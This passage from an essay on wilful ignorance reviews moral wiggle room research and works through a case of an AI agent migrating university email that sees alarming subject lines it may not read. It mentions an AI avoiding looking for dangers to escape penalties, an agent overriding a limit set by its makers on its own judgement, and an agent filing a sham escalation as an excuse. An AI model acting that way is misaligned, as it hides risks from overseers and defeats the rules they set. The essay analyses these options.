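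Someone who cared only about how the money was divided, and would choose B in game 1, would always click, because the information is free and might change their choice. The researchers concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann mentions another possibility, that some people sincerely think they have to make a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) say the original explanation was too vague to test, and they separate the effects of expected damage to one's image, beliefs about social norms and anticipated guilt.

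The behaviour is well established. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, which reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points.

*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant in 14 studies of the same game. The rate ranged from 16% to 73% between studies, so no single figure describes people in general. The rate depends strongly on the default. In one experiment, fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to see the information, and fewer still when they would see it unless they declined. Some of the ignorance in these studies is probably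 inattention. A few people avoid looking to hold themselves to a generous choice, but Grossman and Hua describe this as rare and fragile.

They also report evidence that ignorance can protect people from blame. An AI system could have the same incentive if its developers penalise it for neglecting dangers it knows about but not for failing to notice them, because it would then do better by not looking for any.

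### Telling a duty from an excuse

A blinded assessor, a drug courier and a chooser who doesn't click to reveal information all stay ignorant on purpose. Four questions help distinguish the assessor, who has a duty not to know, from the other two, who use their ignorance as an excuse.

| | Trial assessor | Jewell | Chooser who doesn't click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the ignorance protect? | Everyone who relies on the trial | Jewell | The chooser |
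| Who set the rule? | The trial's organisers | Jewell | The chooser |
| Does someone else hold the knowledge and act on it? | Yes, the keeper of the allocation list | Only people who wanted the drugs to arrive | No |
| Can the agent ask? | Yes, she can take a concern to the trial office | He could have looked, or refused to drive | Yes, with one click |

None of the four is enough without the others. A company may tell its engineers not to put safety concerns in writing so that its directors can later say they knew of none. The engineers did not set this rule, but it exists to protect the company from blame. An organisation can also divide work so that each person properly leaves a question to somebody else and nobody ever answers it. Spiekermann points out that people find it easier to keep convenient beliefs in a group that shares them.

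Whether the agent can ask the people who set the rule matters most when they did not foresee the situation. If it can ask, it doesn't have to choose between obeying a rule that may be harmful and making its own exception. An agent that could easily ask but doesn't starts to look as if it is using its ignorance as an excuse.

Spiekermann argues that people have obligations of inquiry, which are duties to find out facts when doing so is easy and would help a well-meaning person act better. These duties exist because the knowledge would do good, so a rule with an equally good purpose can outweigh them. They can also fall on someone other than the agent that notices a problem.

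### Private messages and signs of danger

Suppose a university uses an AI agent to move students' email to a new system. The agent can see senders, recipients, times and subject lines, but is not allowed to read the messages. At two in the morning, it finds three messages that a student has just sent to a friend. The subject lines are "he's outside again", "please pick up" and "are you awake". The friend has not opened any of them.

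The rule protects the student, so keeping it is not an excuse in the way that Jewell's ignorance was. But she may also come to harm if the agent ignores what it has seen. She might well want someone to read the messages tonight, although the agent can't be sure. The university set the rule, probably without thinking of this situation. The friend could help but doesn't know yet, and if the agent does nothing, perhaps nobody will help. The agent may still be able to ask someone, since the university presumably has a security desk that is open at night.

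There is a reasonable case for looking, because the information could be very valuable to her. The subject lines could be about an ex-partner who has threatened her, or about something harmless, such as a neighbour's cat. Reading one message might quickly settle which it is and reveal where she is. If she is in danger, minutes matter, and most people would forgive the intrusion. If she isn't, reading could prevent a false alarm that brings security staff to her door in the middle of the night.

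The risks are easier to see if we treat the decision as a policy, since copies of the same agent will probably behave alike. Suppose they handle a million mailboxes, that one in a thousand contains subject lines as worrying as these, and that 2% of those students are in danger. A policy of looking would expose the private messages of 980 students who were safe in order to help 20 who were not. Some people would accept that, but the students and the university should decide. People could also abuse the policy by getting alarming words into a subject line, which would make the agent open a message and perhaps reveal what it says.

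The agent can raise the alarm without reading any further. It properly came across the subject lines during its work, and can give the security desk the student's name, the time and those few words. Ignoring them because it isn't allowed to read the rest would be wilful ignorance. A person at the desk can phone her, send someone to her building or authorise a search of her messages. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's procedure likewise has an agent hand over to a person when it can't settle something itself.

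Asking a person first has its own risks. The report discloses private information, even if only three subject lines, and the man outside could work at the desk. Asking also takes time, and nobody may answer. An agent could use the procedure as an excuse, sending a note to an address that nobody checks at night and then carrying on with its work. To prevent this, the university has to name someone who will be on duty, set a deadline for a reply and say what the agent should do if the deadline passes without one.

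If nobody replies, the agent should give the same information to the next contact, such as the emergency services. Reading the messages would help only if the people responding needed a fact nobody else could supply, such as where she is. The university can allow for this in advance by letting the agent open the latest message when every contact has failed, provided it records doing so and tells the student afterwards.

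Without such a provision, an agent that opens the message relies on its own judgement that the people who made the rule would have wanted an exception. It may be right. But the AI in the LessWrong post also decides that loyalty to its makers requires it to override a limit they may have set, and outsiders can't easily tell a good judgement of this kind from a bad one as it is being made. If the agent never opens the message, though, someone will occasionally go without help because the agent lacked one more fact.
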